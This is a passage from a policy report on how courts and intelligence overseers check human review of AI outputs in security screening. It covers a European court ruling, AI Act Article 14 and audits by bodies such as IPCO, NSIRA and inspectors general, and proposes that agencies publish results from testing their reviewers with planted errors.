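- A person examines every match individually, "by non-automated means".
- Reviewers work from clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
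- The unit passes on a match only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and not if it has reason to think the result is discriminatory.
- The unit keeps records of the review, so that others can verify that it was lawful.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities that receive the result prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

A judge who hears a traveller's challenge must also be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs worked. The traveller must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. These requirements are much more specific than Directive 505, under which American personnel can reject an output but have no set criteria for doing so.

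The Court also held that the requirement for criteria to be "set in advance" rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It may be impossible to understand why such a system produced a match. The reviewer would then be unable to check the reasons for the match, and the traveller could not effectively challenge the result in court.

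Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable. Engineers can train a model once, freeze it and test it before anybody uses it. The Court's wording seems to allow a frozen model because it doesn't rewrite its own criteria, but a reviewer may find it just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. The Court's reasoning about opacity would count against both kinds.

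The five-in-six figure is an override rate, the share of matches that reviewers rejected. The Court treated those rejections as correct, but the figure doesn't show how many real suspects the reviewers cleared by mistake, or how many innocent people were in the remaining sixth. The Court required criteria and records for the review, but it didn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers are wrong.

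The directive covers only terrorism and serious crime. When a Belgian court asked whether intelligence services could use the data for their own monitoring, the Court said that list of purposes was exhaustive. The ruling did not set rules for how those services review the output of their other tools.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight more generally. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to design those systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Gaube and colleagues describe such oversight as a way to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. But the article concerns what overseers are able to do, and a provider could comply without anyone counting the errors that overseers catch.

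The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for national security, so a tool that falls under Article 14 at a police force could be exempt at an intelligence service. Police and border agencies have their own exemptions, which the civil liberties group Statewatch discusses in the "Cop out" chapter of *Automating authority*.

### What outside overseers have examined

Outside overseers can see classified material that courts and researchers usually can't, but their published work on AI has mostly covered rules, inventories and legal powers.

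The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it with one. Its 2026 staff report on Section 702 examined people's conduct only in searches for information about Americans, so it doesn't show how well anyone checks AI output.

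Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is studying how the country's security agencies define, use and oversee AI. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) was still in progress that December, and no findings seem to be public yet. NSIRA has a legal right to see almost everything the agencies hold, including classified and legally privileged material but not cabinet confidences. It has also told ministers that it may inspect some technical systems itself, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* (2026). NSIRA could have its own experts re-review a sample of the AI outputs that the agencies accepted, or it could only read the agencies' policies. Its stated aim of finding "potential gaps or risks" is consistent with both approaches.

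The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees covert powers in Britain, approving and inspecting their use by some 600 public bodies. According to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO has defined which uses of AI fall within its remit, and its inspectors now use a framework to identify them. This should establish where agencies use AI, which inspectors have to know before they can test anyone who reviews its output. The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, adds questions to ask about a model, from its first concept to the use of its results. The aid isn't official policy, and it addresses whether using a model is proportionate.

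IPCO's annual report also shows how fragile this access can be. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. He released them only in September 2024, after the commissioner objected. IPCO's funding for 2025/26 was also about 4% lower than the year before, and it warned that more cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Testing reviewers would be an obvious thing to drop because it takes longer than reading policies.

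In October 2025, intelligence overseers from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) compared their work on AI. Australia's inspector-general described an inquiry into how agencies use AI, but the published summary, FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*, contains none of the inquiry's results. *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, from New Zealand's inspector-general (IGIS), covers rules and public information and leaves the agencies' own use of AI to a later report.

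American inspectors general have audited AI in intelligence because the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 required it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the Department of Energy had met only one of the two requirements for which it was primarily responsible. The department could not meet most of the other 11 until the Director of National Intelligence acted, for example by issuing policies on buying and using AI. In a similar audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office were in the early stages of adopting AI. The FBI had published a policy, set up an ethics council and made an inventory of its uses of AI.

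These audits mattered because an agency that doesn't know which tools it has can't test the people who use them. But they measured compliance with administrative requirements, and an agency could have met all 13 without its reviewers catching a wrong output. A Senate bill in the current U.S. Congress includes a section on reviewing how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting, but the Director of National Intelligence would conduct that review, so it would not be an outside check.

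In 2022, the Dutch intelligence review committee, the CTIVD, examined automated tools for searching open sources. It focused mainly on whether the law set clear enough limits on these tools, rather than on how well analysts check what the tools find.

None of these overseers is known to have published the share of wrong AI outputs that an agency's reviewers catch.

### What agencies could publish

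Agencies have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If an agency announced that its linguists missed four in ten mistranslations from a particular dialect, people with something to hide would start using that dialect. Publishing test items would make them useless. In 2024 an advisory group urged Canada's security agencies to publish detailed descriptions of the AI they used or planned to use. meadowlakeNOW reports that two of the agencies agreed transparency was important but said their security mandates limited what they could disclose. Overseers also accept some secrecy. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page, much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, though it releases unclassified versions where it can.

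The case is strongest for results broken down by tool, language or target. It is much weaker for whether an agency tests its reviewers at all. Without helping an adversary much, an agency could publish once a year:

- how many of its AI tools can lead to action against a person, and how many of those had a seeded test or blind re-review that year
- how many test items it used in total
- how many of the tested tools met a standard for reviewers that the agency had fixed beforehand
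- what it did about the ones that failed, in general terms
- the overall share of planted errors caught, in a broad band such as 60% to 80%, a year late

Airports, like intelligence agencies, face attackers who would like to know their weaknesses. One airport still gave researchers four years of screeners' results, including how often covert testers got real prohibited items past the X-ray position, and the researchers published the figures without naming the airport. The FBI's compliance rates for Section 702 searches are also public.

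The public would still have to trust whoever ran the test, and Green's demand for proof in advance has the same problem. An overseer could reduce it by writing the test items and keeping the answers. The agency's technicians would insert the items, and the overseer would count how many were accepted. The overseer would need staff who know what a convincing false flag looks like, and an office with a shrinking budget couldn't test every tool this way. It could begin with the tools that put people's names on watchlists or target lists.
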